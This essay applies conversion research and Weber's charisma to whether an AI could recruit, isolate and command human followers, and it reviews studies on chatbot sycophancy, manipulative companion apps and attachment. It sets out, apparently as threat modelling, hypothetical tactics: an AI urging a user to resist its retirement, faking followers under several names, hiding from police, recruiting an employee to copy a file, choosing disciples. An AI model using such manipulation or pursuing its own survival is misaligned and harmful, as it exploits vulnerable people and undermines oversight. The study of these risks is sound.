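Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested all seven conditions on Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement whose American members chanted to a sacred scroll and claimed to number over 200,000. Snow had spent a year and a half in the movement as a nominal convert. He and Phillips also drew a random sample of 504 members' testimonies from its newspaper, and 330 had enough detail to show how the member had joined. The newspaper existed partly to promote the movement, so the testimonies came mainly from its most committed members.

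Friends had brought in 58% of the 330 and relatives another 24%. The remaining 18% had met the movement through strangers, usually on the street, and Snow had the impression that those who converted had first made friends in the local group. Contact was intensive, with discussion meetings four evenings a week and a "Junior Group Leader" for each newcomer. This leader, usually the person who had recruited him, visited him at home, helped him chant correctly and took him out to recruit others.

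There was much less support for the conditions that were supposed to exist beforehand. Only 22% of members had seen their problems in religious terms before they joined, and no more than that could be called seekers. Members recalled an average of three personal problems each, but this is weak evidence for the role of tension because Americans in general report many problems. In a 1957 national survey, about 41% had experienced trouble in their marriages and 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. Some converts also said they discovered their problems only after they began to chant. One young man remembered thinking he was "pretty cool" at the time, but now believed he had been a total loser.

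Turning points have the same weakness. Of the 330, 72% mentioned an event such as a divorce, a lost job or the draft, but they seldom called it a turning point. They reserved that phrase for moments inside the movement. One woman's was the 1974 convention in San Diego, where the movement's leader turned and waved in her direction. Converts tend to see their earlier lives as leading up to their conversion, so their testimonies are a poor guide to what caused it.

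Snow and Phillips also found no sign that members' ties to outsiders had to be weak, and some members' relationships improved. The movement taught that people cause their own misfortunes, so converts stopped blaming their parents and flatmates. It also encouraged them to stay close to outsiders, because any outsider might join. Snow and Phillips suggested that the Unification Church was different because its members lived communally and the public thought it peculiar. In Galanter's workshop data, people who joined had weaker outside ties than equally convinced people who left, which fits that suggestion.

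In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, Greil and Rudy (1984) looked for the same conditions in ten case studies, including the original one and Snow's. They found seeking in six of the ten groups and weakened outside ties in six. Both were more common in groups that the public stigmatised and that required members to give up their former roles. They set aside tension, turning points and a religious way of solving problems, largely because converts' memories were doubtful evidence. They concluded that only affective bonds and intensive interaction were indispensable, because they found bonds in eight of the ten groups and interaction in all ten.

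The second count includes two doubtful cases. Greil and Rudy's table lists no evidence on interaction for the Mormons. The other case is a UFO group that they included because it demanded very high commitment, although it discouraged close contact among its members. On a stricter count, the same eight groups had both bonds and interaction. Greil and Rudy doubted that the two exceptions involved real conversion, because the study of Mormons had shown a change of church without measuring a change of outlook, and the UFO group's recruits had believed in much the same things before they joined. That may be right, but then people who already agree with a group might join it without first making friends there. Greil and Rudy added that they had often had to accept each researcher's own verdict, and that the studies treated everyone in a group as having joined for the same reasons.

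Lofland himself moved away from the model's picture of outside forces pushing people into a group. By 1978 he was urging students to examine "how people go about converting themselves". Someone who has half decided to join will naturally seek out the members' company, so his friendship with them is partly a result of his interest in the group as well as a cause of it.

### First contact by other routes

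James Lewis raises a different objection in *Social Networks and Conversion* (2014). He uses data on a variety of new religions to argue that existing networks are not always the main way converts first encounter a group. He adds that the main route changes as a movement develops. In his view, researchers missed this because they assumed that all such groups had similar members and usually studied each group at a single period.

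The Mormons' own figures give him some support. The LDS Church's *What Are Nonmembers Interested In?* (1977) reports a study of converts in which 50% had looked into the church because of a member's example and invitation, 9% had been contacted by missionaries, and 36% had made the first contact themselves. These figures are compatible with Stark and Bainbridge's, which give the share of contacts that produced a convert, not the share of converts who came by each route. But the church's figures do show that more than a third of the converts in this study approached it on their own initiative, even though it is famous for recruiting through friends. Scholars also disagree about China. Everton cites one study in which illegal house churches found many of their members outside existing networks, and another in which 90% of rural Christians had first encountered Christianity through someone they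 knew.

Lewis's argument weakens the claim that people join groups because they already have friends there. It weakens Lofland and Stark's account much less, because they allowed the bond to form after the first meeting. Miss Lee was new to the area, and her first convert there, a housewife they call Bertha, had not known her before. The doctrine then spread through existing friendships to two other housewives, the husband of one of them, and then his workmate Elmer. An AI would usually start with a stranger, as Miss Lee did, because people generally open a chatbot for their own reasons, without a member to introduce them. Recruitment would then depend on whether a strong enough bond forms later. If it does, the user may bring in her husband and friends, so the AI need not befriend them all from scratch.

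### One friend or a circle of friends

Studies of recruitment often count any social tie, whether to a wife or a coworker. *Ideology and Recruitment in Religious Groups* (1984) criticized the literature for not making clear what kind of tie was involved or whether it differed between groups. A "bond" can mean a recruit's attachment to one person, whose word he trusts and whose company he wants to keep. It can also mean his membership in a circle of people who know one another, notice what he does and may think less of him for it.

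The second kind of bond can make people act even when they don't believe. Roger Finke and Stark, whom Everton quotes, argue that people with no close relationships can break rules freely because they have no attachments to lose. Everton's best example is churchgoing among Black Americans in the South, where the church was historically the centre of social life and a source of mutual aid and standing. Some scholars suspected that many people there attended mainly to keep their neighbours' good opinion, and would come just often enough to keep it. In a 1979–80 national survey, 40.7% of respondents in the rural South attended a few times a month, compared with 20.9% outside the South. People who saw their friends more often also attended more, but only in the South. As Everton says, how often people see friends is a weak measure of their networks, so this evidence is only suggestive.

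In human groups, a newcomer who befriends a recruiter nearly always forms bonds with other members too, because the recruiter soon introduces him to everyone else. Bertha accepted the doctrine when Miss Lee was the only believer she knew. But she became fully committed only when Miss Lee lived a few dozen yards away and Bertha's own friends were converting too, so nobody can tell how much of her commitment was due to Miss Lee and how much to her friends.

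A person can easily form a friendship with an AI without joining a group. For example, a chatbot could have a thousand devoted users who have never met one another. One of them, Ruth, talks to it every evening and trusts it more than she trusts her sister. It tells her that the company plans to retire it and asks her to write to the newspapers. She may well do it out of affection. But if she puts it off, she can tell the chatbot that she has sent the letter, or close the application for a week, and nobody else will know or ask her about it. She also has only the chatbot's word that anyone else cares, and her sister thinks the idea is absurd.

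Now suppose the chatbot introduces Ruth to nine other users, and the ten of them start talking every Sunday. The other nine have all written their letters and want to know how hers is going. They don't share her doubts, and if she gave up the cause, she would lose friends as well as a chatbot. A group of ten contains 45 pairs, so sorting all thousand users into such groups would create 4,500 ties between people who had none before. Many of those ties could survive if the chatbot were shut down. Without the introductions, the followers would have only the chatbot in common, and a single software update could cut them all off from it.

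Introducing members to each other would also carry risks for the AI. Members who talk to each other can compare what it has told them, and a disillusioned one can warn the rest or lead the police to them. An AI that needed one employee to copy one file might do better not to introduce him to anyone. The newly married student chose his wife over all his new friends, which shows that one tie can outweigh a group. An AI could benefit from this if the user is more attached to it than to anyone else, but many users have a spouse or a sister like Ruth's.

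A chatbot is available at every hour, so it could supply part of what Lofland and Stark meant by intensive interaction without any introductions. But they meant contact with total converts and physical closeness to them. Elmer lived in the same house as a woman who had given her life to the cause, and a Junior Group Leader showed newcomers what a member does all day. A chatbot can encourage a user to make sacrifices, but it can't set the same example because it has no job or savings to give up. Other followers could set that example, and an AI might try to fake them by writing under several names.

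Companies also sell chatbots to individuals. König (1999), in *Patterns of Movement Recruitment*, argues that New Age and other movements that market themselves like products attract people who lack close networks, so these movements lack support from grassroots groups. If the users who become most attached to a chatbot also lack close networks, an AI could not rely on existing circles of friends to keep them committed or recruit others, and would have to build those circles itself.

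## Love bombing and isolation

Miss Lee's first converts took months to become attached to her and to one another. By the 1970s the Unification Church's branch around San Francisco was trying to produce the same attachment in a weekend by giving newcomers concentrated affection and attention, which members called "love bombing". Members used the phrase warmly, as Moon did in a 1978 speech about how much his followers smiled. The Children of God, another movement, also adopted it. Critics came to use it as an accusation. In *Cults in Our Midst*, Singer described a coordinated effort, usually directed by leaders, in which established members flood recruits with flattery, touching and attention to their every remark.

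A chatbot can supply unlimited affectionate talk, but it has no remote camp to take people to. Whether an AI could recruit as the Californians did therefore depends on how much of their success came from the affection and how much from the camp.

### The Californian workshops

Lofland went back to the Unification Church a decade after his study with Stark and found a very different operation. He thought it might prove "one of the most ingenious, sophisticated and effective conversion organizations ever devised". His article *"Becoming a World-Saver" Revisited* (1977) divides the Church's conversion process into five stages.

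In the first step, picking up, members started conversations with young strangers in public places and invited them to dinner, usually without mentioning Moon. Hooking took place at the dinner. One member looked after each guest all evening, found out what he cared about and presented the group to suit his interests. Chris Edwards, a former member, described how recruiters told guests personal things, some of them invented, so that the guests would confide in return. A recruiter might claim to love country music because the guest did. The evening ended with an uplifting talk and an invitation to spend a weekend in the country.

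Lofland called what happened there encapsulating. Guests spent every waking moment in scheduled activities, nearly always in a group, with little sleep and no newspapers or broadcasts. Each conclusion in the lectures seemed to follow from the last. Loving, which Lofland considered central to the method, went on at the same time. Members hugged the guests, held their hands, praised them and sang to them. In the final stage, committing, members urged guests to stay for a week and then for longer, while the guests gradually learned whose movement it was and began to work for it.

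Edwards went through all this at the Boonville camp. According to a review of his memoir in The New York Review of Books, he was helping to indoctrinate newcomers by his fourth week and was a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner.

Lofland admired the method's design, but he had no comparison group against which to measure its results. Barker's and Galanter's figures show that most people who attended the church's workshops elsewhere did not join. Edwards is an example of what the method could do when it worked.

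### What affection does to a newcomer

The simplest effect is reward. The psychologists Zimbardo, Ebbesen and Maslach listed the rewards members gave freely at such places: smiles, approval, praise, physical contact and apparent love. A guest who gets these whenever he turns up, listens and joins in will tend to do all three more often.

Affection also makes people feel obliged to give something back. The guest has eaten the group's food and taken up its members' weekend, so walking out of the lecture feels rude. A small experiment by the psychologist Dennis Regan (1971) suggests that this sense of obligation doesn't depend on fondness. Students who had received an unrequested Coke from another participant later bought about twice as many raffle tickets from him, whether or not they liked him.

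Finally, the group can withdraw its affection. Zimbardo and his colleagues noted that when a recruit objected or broke a rule, everyone reacted at once with sadness, never with anger. Anger would give the recruit a reason to leave, but the group's sadness makes him feel that he has hurt people who were kind to him.

These effects probably explain why guests stayed to the end of a programme better than they explain who joined, because Galanter's late dropouts were as attached to the group as those who did join.

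Plenty of harmless organisations are also nice to newcomers. Three questions help to separate love bombing from an ordinary welcome:

- Is it conditional? The warmth cools if the newcomer disagrees or declines to join.
- Is it coordinated? Somebody has planned who will befriend him and how.
- Is its purpose concealed? He would behave differently if he knew what the friendliness was for.

A parish that posts greeters at the door coordinates its welcome, but visitors know why the greeters are there and will get the same handshake next year even if they never join. The Californian workshops met all three conditions. Concealment was also common elsewhere in the church. Members in different parts of the country told Galanter that about half the recruits of the early 1970s had been recruited through deception.

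The test deliberately leaves out sincerity. Singer thought the friendship was feigned, but many members had been through the same welcome themselves and were probably sincere. Their sincerity made little difference to what the guest experienced or what the organisers wanted from him. Leaving it out also makes the test usable on an AI, since nobody knows how to determine whether an AI's affection is real.

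### Three kinds of isolation

Isolation can mean that a person is in a place he can't easily leave, has lost touch with people who might disagree with the group, or hears only the group's version of the facts. At a camp all three occur together, which makes it easy to treat them as one thing.

A Columbia undergraduate's account of a week at Barrytown, the church's seminary in New York State, helps to distinguish them. He went in 1975 to do research, and he already opposed the doctrine and loathed the politics. After two days he was seriously doubting beliefs he had held since he was thirteen. The rules allowed him to confide only in an assigned "buddy", a long-standing member. Smoking was also forbidden, but he crept out of the dormitory at night to smoke and met other young men doing the same. Five of them began to compare their doubts, and two days later they were openly refusing the buddy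 system. When he insisted on leaving at the end of the week, the members promised to call a taxi but never did. He called one himself, and his backpack went missing until he threatened to sue.

This is one hostile visitor's recollection, and he might have left anyway. But it suggests the physical isolation was weaker than it looked, since a missing backpack only delayed him. He blamed a structured programme of thought reform for nearly making him give in, and credited his departure to luck and to cigarettes, which led him to other people with doubts. Galanter also saw how much the church relied on controlling conversation. At a workshop he observed, leaders kept enough members in each small discussion group to head off dissent, often before anyone had voiced it.

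Physical isolation, almost by definition, requires control of a place, and so does nearly complete informational isolation. At Boonville, a member put her ear next to Edwards's to listen in on his one permitted call home, which would be much harder to arrange if he were living in his own flat. Social isolation doesn't require control of a place, because a recruiter can persuade a man that his sister doesn't understand him, or take up all the evenings he used to spend with her.

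A chatbot user is at home, has the rest of the internet on the same device, and can leave whenever he likes. But he is worse off than the undergraduate in one respect, because nobody else is in the conversation to look sceptical or step outside. The church had to use buddies and rules to keep recruits apart, whereas chatbot users normally talk to the chatbot alone.

### Affection from chatbots

CREST's *twist how beliefs may come and go*, written for a British research centre on security threats, lists "intense virtual contact" with a single person as one way a group can love-bomb a newcomer. Popular chatbots offer anyone contact that intense. Their warmth is more uniformly coordinated than any camp's, because one company trains one system that talks to millions of people. This coordination is only partly concealed, since users know they are dealing with a commercial product, though few know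 what its training rewarded. The warmth is also usually unconditional, since most assistants stay friendly however often the user contradicts them.

Companion apps, which sell a simulated friend or partner, put more pressure on users who try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found that roughly four in ten drew a manipulative reply. Some replies made the user feel guilty, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some described the character grabbing the user's arm. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, but from a very low baseline, because people who say goodbye to a neutral chatbot hardly write anything more. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, and the neediest and most coercive replies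 also made them more inclined to abandon the app. Like the missing backpack, the tactic delays people and annoys them.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 3,500 people to versions of a model whose internal activity had been altered to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over a month of use, people came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less but showed more signs of attachment, such as distress at separation. The conversations did not clearly improve their emotional or social health. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can itself cause attachment, at least over a month.

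It is less certain whether chatbots also draw people away from one another. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. The voices at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. In every condition, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

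Only that last result sounds like social isolation, and it is the weakest because participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use may have displaced friends, or people with few friends may have talked more. The direction of cause was similarly unclear for Galanter's recruits, who had weak ties outside the group. All nine groups in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show how participants would have fared without one.

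### Agreement and the narrowing of advice

A chatbot can also weaken someone's ties to other people by taking his side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or harming someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model. Participants who got a flattering model became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again.

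A chatbot can damage a user's relationships with other people without anyone intending it. If a man talks to one after every argument with his wife, and it always agrees with him, it will gradually have some of the same effect as a recruiter telling a newcomer that his family can't understand him. The experiments measured intentions straight after a conversation, so any estimate of the damage over a year is a guess.

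In extreme cases the agreement extends to delusions. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations in which a user moves over 12 turns from mild loneliness to a fixed delusion and then to acting on it. Another model scored each reply from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (endorsing or elaborating it). The average score was 0.91, and in about 40% of the conversations the model never suggested that the user seek help. The paper calls the result an "echo chamber of one".

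The phrase describes informational isolation well, but the benchmark can't show that chatbots cause it, because the script makes the user withdraw from other people in turns seven to nine whatever the model has told him. Scores also vary widely around the average of nearly 1. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.26, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.34. GPT-5 scored 0.42, compared with 1.08 for its predecessor GPT-4o, so developers can evidently reduce the problem, and scores for models from 2025 may be a poor guide to those now in use.

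*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, used automated classifiers to search about 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where the model might seriously distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe distortion of beliefs was the most common kind and turned up in roughly one conversation in 1,300. Severe attachment to the model turned up in around one in 1,200. Users rated the potentially distorting conversations higher than others, which fits the flattery experiments and gives a company that trains on ratings a bad incentive.

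These rates are low, but a product with many millions of daily conversations would still produce thousands of such cases a day. The workshops similarly failed with most guests but could still recruit enough people to fill a house. The two cases differ in what people did next. Some users sent confrontational messages or ended relationships because of what the model had told them. They gave something up by doing so, but they were acting on their own mistaken beliefs, and the study does not describe a following that worked for Claude.

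### From attachment to service

An AI that wanted helpers would have to use affection deliberately, and models can do something like this when a person gives them the goal. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) tested eight models on 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as financial scams, and checked the conversations for 15 manipulative strategies. Most models took on many of the tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, but used manipulative strategies heavily in the tasks it accepted. Four of the models also had to persuade people with particular weaknesses, such as anxiety or a hatred of conflict. When the models had information about a weakness, they adapted their tactics to it, even when the goal was innocent.

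This is more or less hooking, which means finding out what moves the guest and using it. But the targets were language models, mostly GPT-4o playing a role, and conversations lasted at most 15 turns. Success with them doesn't show how many people would give in. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the refusal rates are also out of date.

None of these experiments asked an attached user to make a sacrifice for the chatbot. A month-long trial like Kirk and colleagues' could test this by having each version tell its users at the end that the company was about to retire it, and ask them to give up half their payment to prevent that. The difference in how often users of the warm and cool versions agreed would measure how much a chatbot's affection increases people's willingness to sacrifice for it. Researchers would need to explain the deception afterwards, but the sums could be small.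 So far, the evidence supports attachment, longer use and perhaps some loss of human company, which are enough to make someone a fan, but it doesn't show how many fans would become followers.

One reason to expect love bombing by an AI to win few followers is that anyone can have a chatbot's affection. A friend's attention means something partly because the friend could have spent the evening with someone else, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing to talk to anyone. People do seem to value a chatbot's attention less for this reason. *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but that the effect was weaker when people knew an AI had written them.

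The discount is too small to prevent attachment. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the simple chatbot ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. The participants in the month-long trials also knew they were talking to software, so the results already reflect any discount they applied. The affection at Boonville wasn't exclusive either, and guests could see everyone else at the table getting the same treatment.

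I expect users' discounting of a chatbot's warmth to matter more when the chatbot asks for something. Warmth that takes the chatbot no effort can be just as pleasant to receive, but the user feels less indebted because the chatbot hasn't cooked him dinner or given up a weekend for him. An AI could try to get round this by persuading the user that he is the one person it truly knows or has chosen, and memory of past conversations would make that more believable. The models in Au Yeung and colleagues' tests were bad at withholding this kind of flattery. They endorsed delusions most readily when the user believed he had a grand or messianic role.

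## Charismatic authority, and whether an AI could hold it

People want to please those who show them affection, but they don't usually feel bound to obey a friend. Some people, though, have given up their ordinary lives for leaders they had never met. David Berg, who founded the Children of God, began preaching to hippies in Huntington Beach, California, in 1968, and from 1970 he kept a low profile in Europe and led mostly by post. According to Christianity Today's *The Children of God* (1977), he wrote more than 500 letters in five years and sent them to his communes, which printed them and gave them out on street corners. By then the movement had 800 communes in seventy countries and reportedly 5,000 full-time disciples. Most of them could only have known him through his letters. A chatbot also reaches people mainly through text, so it matters what gave Berg's letters their force.

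### Weber's definition

Sociologists usually explain such obedience by charismatic authority, a concept they owe to Max Weber. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, said that someone has authority over a group when its members will probably obey his commands, normally because they believe he has a right to give them. To obey, in this sense, is to act on a command because it is a command, whatever one thinks of its content. Weber distinguished three grounds for believing in the right:

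- Legal authority rests on rules. People obey a tax inspector because the law gives her office certain powers, and only within those powers.
- Traditional authority rests on custom. People obey a hereditary chief out of personal loyalty, within limits that custom sets.
- Charismatic authority rests on devotion to one person's extraordinary holiness, heroism or example. People obey a prophet because they trust him and his revelation, and he may overturn both law and custom.

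Weber defined charisma as the quality that leads followers to treat someone as having "supernatural, superhuman, or at least specifically exceptional powers". It did not matter to his definition whether the person really had them. He counted Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as probably charismatic, though he allowed that Smith might have been a swindler.

People now also use "charisma" to mean charm, expertise or celebrity. Weber excluded influence that comes from erotic attractiveness or skill in discussion, since charming people get their way without anyone thinking they have a right to command. A patient follows his doctor's instructions because he thinks she knows what will cure him, but her expertise covers only medicine, and he can ask another doctor. Celebrities have admirers, but few of those admirers would take orders from them. Dawson (2009), in *The Study of New Religious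 Movements and the Process of Radicalization*, calls the glamour of film stars and business leaders "pseudo-charisma". In his view, followers of a truly charismatic leader see that leader, however vaguely, as the expression of superhuman forces.

Weber's description of the pure type contains five conditions, which can be checked separately:

1. Recognition. Followers believe the leader has a gift that ordinary people lack.
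2. Mission. He claims a calling and imposes new obligations in its name.
3. Duty. Followers feel obliged to recognise and obey him, and they think that people who refuse are failing in a duty.
4. Proof. He keeps producing signs of his gift, such as miracles, victories or benefits to his followers.
5. Disciples. He calls a circle of helpers for their own gifts. They have no salary, career or fixed duties.

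Weber thought charisma lasts only while followers recognise it, but that they see recognising it as a duty, not a favour they can withdraw. A disciple who doubts his prophet may therefore blame himself rather than the prophet. This protects a leader from a few disappointments but not from a long run of them. In China, Weber says, a drought or flood could force the emperor to do public penance or even abdicate, because it suggested that he was not the true Son of Heaven.

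Pure charisma is hard to sustain because it depends on one person's continued success. Weber used "routinisation" to mean its gradual change into something more ordinary, with rules, salaries and a settled way of choosing the next leader. Heller's *Depersonalized Charisma in Institutional History* quotes Weber as saying that people must first come to credit a family or an office with the extraordinary power. A Catholic priest, for example, can give absolution whatever his personal gifts, because the power belongs to his office.

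### Who makes a leader charismatic

Most sociologists think followers do at least as much as the leader to create charisma, though people often picture it as something the leader has, such as a magnetic voice or a piercing stare. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues that charismatic authority is a social status that depends more on followers' recognition than on the leader's magnetism, and that Weber thought so too. Bryan Wilson describes charisma as a successful claim to power on supernatural grounds, a description John Walliss quotes with approval in *Charisma, Volatility and Violence*.

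Roy Wallis (a different sociologist from John Walliss) developed this view in detail from his study of the Children of God. In his account, the people close to Berg treated him as a prophet, and he gave them important places in God's plan. This raised the standing of both sides, so both had reason to keep the arrangement going. Joosse (2017) argues in *Max Weber's Disciples* that most studies have neglected this inner circle, which Weber called the charismatic aristocracy. Its importance is clear in Berg's case. A disciple in a distant commune could not watch Berg do anything remarkable, but he lived among people who treated each new letter as prophecy.

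Followers can also push a person into the role. Kaj Sotala describes this in an essay on the forum LessWrong, drawing on his own experience of readers who had begun to idealise him and on an interview with Michael Taft, a meditation teacher. Taft thinks many people never lose an infant's wish for a wholly dependable caretaker. Such people look for someone who fits, and they will try to make a guru of a teacher who does not want to be one. They in effect love-bomb him, praising him and following his advice, so he concludes that he is doing good and could do more by accepting their deference.

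When an admirer idealised him, Taft would swear or pick his nose in front of them until they stopped. He also taught in his own living room, where students could see what he was like. Modesty seems to work less well. One reader of the essay remembered a community leader telling him not to put much weight on anything the leader said, which made the leader seem wiser.

These are anecdotes, but they suggest how a chatbot could become a guru without planning to. If some users enjoy deferring to a chatbot and rate it highly for playing along, training on their ratings could teach it to accept their deference. Telling them that it is only a language model might then help as little as the community leader's modesty did.

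Followers can't make a prophet out of just anyone, though. Dawson says that hundreds of new religions appear in North America every few years and that very few last long enough for anyone to notice them. He lists five things that make charisma more likely:

- People face a crisis that seems somehow ultimate.
- Traditional and legal authorities have broken down.
- The culture already has a place for charismatic claims.
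- The leader's message fits what people are worried about.
- The leader believes, and convinces others, that nobody else can put things right.

A leader who succeeds must then keep up his image, stop his followers from identifying with him too closely, manage routinisation and go on producing successes. Dawson thinks these four tasks make charismatic authority less stable than the other kinds. Shoko Asahara, who led the Japanese movement Aum Shinrikyo, failed at the last. He predicted that his party would win the February 1990 general election and that he would top the ballot. According to Walliss, he got 1,783 votes in a district that cast about 500,000. Asahara kept his movement, but announced that it would give up saving the world and save only its own members. This suggests that a failed prediction can turn a group inward without ending the leader's authority.

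### Spirits, oracles and dead founders

If charisma depends on what followers attribute to a leader, the leader may not have to be human. Followers can attribute an extraordinary gift to anything that seems to speak to them. They have done so with spirits, oracles and the dead, and have obeyed them. An AI also speaks to people, and can do so more fluently than any of these, so it could hold charismatic authority.

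But a living person nearly always spoke for the spirit, and the followers may have been obeying that person rather than the spirit. In the Order of the Solar Temple, a secretive group with members in Switzerland, France and Quebec, Joseph Di Mambro claimed to be in contact with "ascended masters", and he decided what they demanded. Members saw these masters appear at rituals, sometimes along with the Holy Grail or King Arthur's sword. Walliss reports that the apparitions were produced with lighting, sound effects, slides and home-made props, possibly helped by hallucinogens that members took unknowingly.

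Sincere mediums also keep control of the figures they channel. J. Z. Knight, an American, says she channels Ramtha, an ancient warrior. His thousands of students can hear only what she says in his name. When another medium said that she channelled him too, Knight sued, and Austria's Supreme Court ruled in her favour in 1997.

The oracle at Delphi left room for other people to decide what its words meant. According to Herodotus, it told the Athenians, who were facing a Persian invasion in 480 BC, that a wooden wall would save them. Some older citizens thought this meant the fence that had once surrounded the Acropolis. Themistocles, a politician who had spent years building up the navy, argued that it meant ships, and the Athenians followed him. The oracle had some power, because everyone had to argue in its terms. But it could not correct a wrong interpretation, and the winning one supported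 a policy Themistocles already favoured.

Founders depend even more on their followers after they die. *The Social Construction of Prophecy in The Family International* finds that prophecy became more frequent in the Children of God, by then called The Family, after Berg died in 1994. One might have expected it to become rarer as the group settled into a routine. Berg had been the main source of prophecy and produced it only occasionally, but his successors published a constant stream of it through many channels and used it to justify the group's controversial practices. More members took part in decisions as a result. Members received the messages, and their leaders decided which ones to publish as official.

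The best example of a non-human authority may be the Sikh scripture. Sikhs have regarded it as their living Guru since the last human Guru died in 1708, and they open it at random to receive a *hukam*, or command. No interpreter controls which passage comes up, although readers still have to work out how it applies to them. Sikhism is a long-established religion whose authority has become an office, so it shows little about how a new charismatic following would start, but it does show that people can sincerely treat a text as their leader. Sikh authorities also protect the scripture's status. Open Forum reports that the religion's governing body has banned the use of generative AI to depict the gurus and scriptures, though a Sikh chatbot already exists.

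In all these cases, living people chose the words or decided how to apply them. The cases support the claim that followers will accept a non-human source of commands, but they don't show that such a source can direct anyone without human help. A chatbot is different because it writes its own answers, and it can correct a user who misunderstands one and then set him a task. Religion Watch's *Is AI learning how to transform religion?* (2025) summarises the French political scientist François Mabille's argument that AI helps to write the sacred message, whereas scrolls and printing presses passed it on.

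The two remaining human interpreters are the user and the company. *Virtually Shamans* (Hau and Krause-Jensen, 2025) compares chatbot users to shamans, who go between ordinary life and an opaque other realm. The user writes the prompts and decides what the replies mean, so he may partly be obeying himself. In *Is AI a Religion?*, Harrison-Clarke worries that when people consult ChatGPT as they once consulted a church, power passes to the platforms and to men like Sam Altman and Elon Musk. That is plausible as long as the system does what its owners intend. But if an AI had acquired aims that its developer had not noticed, the developer would not know what it was going to say, whereas Di Mambro knew what his masters would say.

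### Weber's conditions applied to an AI

Recognition looks like the easiest condition for an AI to meet. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, observe that systems that seem able to retrieve almost any knowledge invite words such as "omniscience". Belief that an AI is all-knowing or all-powerful is also a prominent theme in clinical reports of people who became deluded while using chatbots. The anthropologist Webb Keane, in a talk announced in UC Santa Barbara's *From Talking Tools to Metahumans* (2026), argued that insights may seem divine when nobody can explain their source.

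Some users already behave as subordinates. Sharma and colleagues searched Claude conversations and found a group of users who called the model "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for basic decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. These exchanges covered money, relationships and physical safety, and some lasted more than 100 turns. However, titles in the same group also included "mistress" and "daddy", and some users asked for punishment, so part of this may have been sexual role-play.

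Current conditions may also favor a new authority. Pollak and colleagues describe people losing agreement on whom to believe and feeling that everything is about to change. This resembles the crisis and the breakdown of older authorities on Dawson's list. But their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how many people feel this way.

A mission is harder for an AI to supply, because an ordinary assistant adopts the user's goals and has no cause of its own. Religious chatbots mostly take theirs from an existing religion. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines "algorithmic religious authority" as the legitimacy people see in systems that generate religious guidance. Some of the chatbots it surveys present themselves as educational, while others give answers resembling fatwas, the rulings of Islamic scholars. GitaGPT speaks as Krishna but takes its guidance from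 the Bhagavad Gita. This is traditional authority, because the user trusts the scripture. Weber's prophet says "It is written... but I say unto you", placing his own word above scripture.

An AI with aims of its own might say something like that, and its own freedom or survival would be an obvious cause to preach. It could draw on the religious language people already use about AI. *AI and Religion* (Prohl, 2026) quotes Altman calling AI a "magical intelligence in the sky".

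Duty is the condition an AI is least likely to meet at present. *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) cites a Pew survey which found that about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under thirty, now use chatbots for emotional support or advice. But someone who asks for advice can ignore it. Shipley, a scholar of religion, thinks AI becomes charismatic "one person at a time", as each reply seems more perceptive about the user than the last. He borrows the term "generative charisma" for this and contrasts it with the usual case, in which followers recognise a leader together.

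That contrast is a bigger problem for the AI than Shipley suggests. Weber noted that people who stayed home from a war leader's expedition met with disdain, even when joining was formally voluntary. People who ignore a chatbot face no such disdain. The head of a company that sells video calls with an AI Jesus at $1.99 a minute says users feel a little accountable to the AI, but he has a commercial interest in saying so.

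A chatbot can repeatedly supply proofs of its ability by diagnosing a rash, fixing code or explaining a tax form. It also gets better with each new version, which would help with Dawson's problem of producing new successes. But these are proofs of competence, and people can see them without becoming believers. A user who has watched a chatbot solve a hard equation has good reason to trust its algebra, but no obvious reason to obey if it tells him to leave his wife. To turn competence into a right to command, the AI would have to persuade him that its knowledge came with a calling and that he was part of it.

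Disciples could do some of this persuading. An AI that talks to millions of people could pick out the most gifted and devoted, tell each that he has been called, and have them persuade the others. They would provide the disdain for doubters that a private conversation lacks. But they would also interpret the AI for other followers, and they would have interests of their own. Berg's lieutenants gained from treating him as a prophet, but an AI's lieutenants might gain more by interpreting its messages to suit themselves.

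### Charismatic voices and robot preachers

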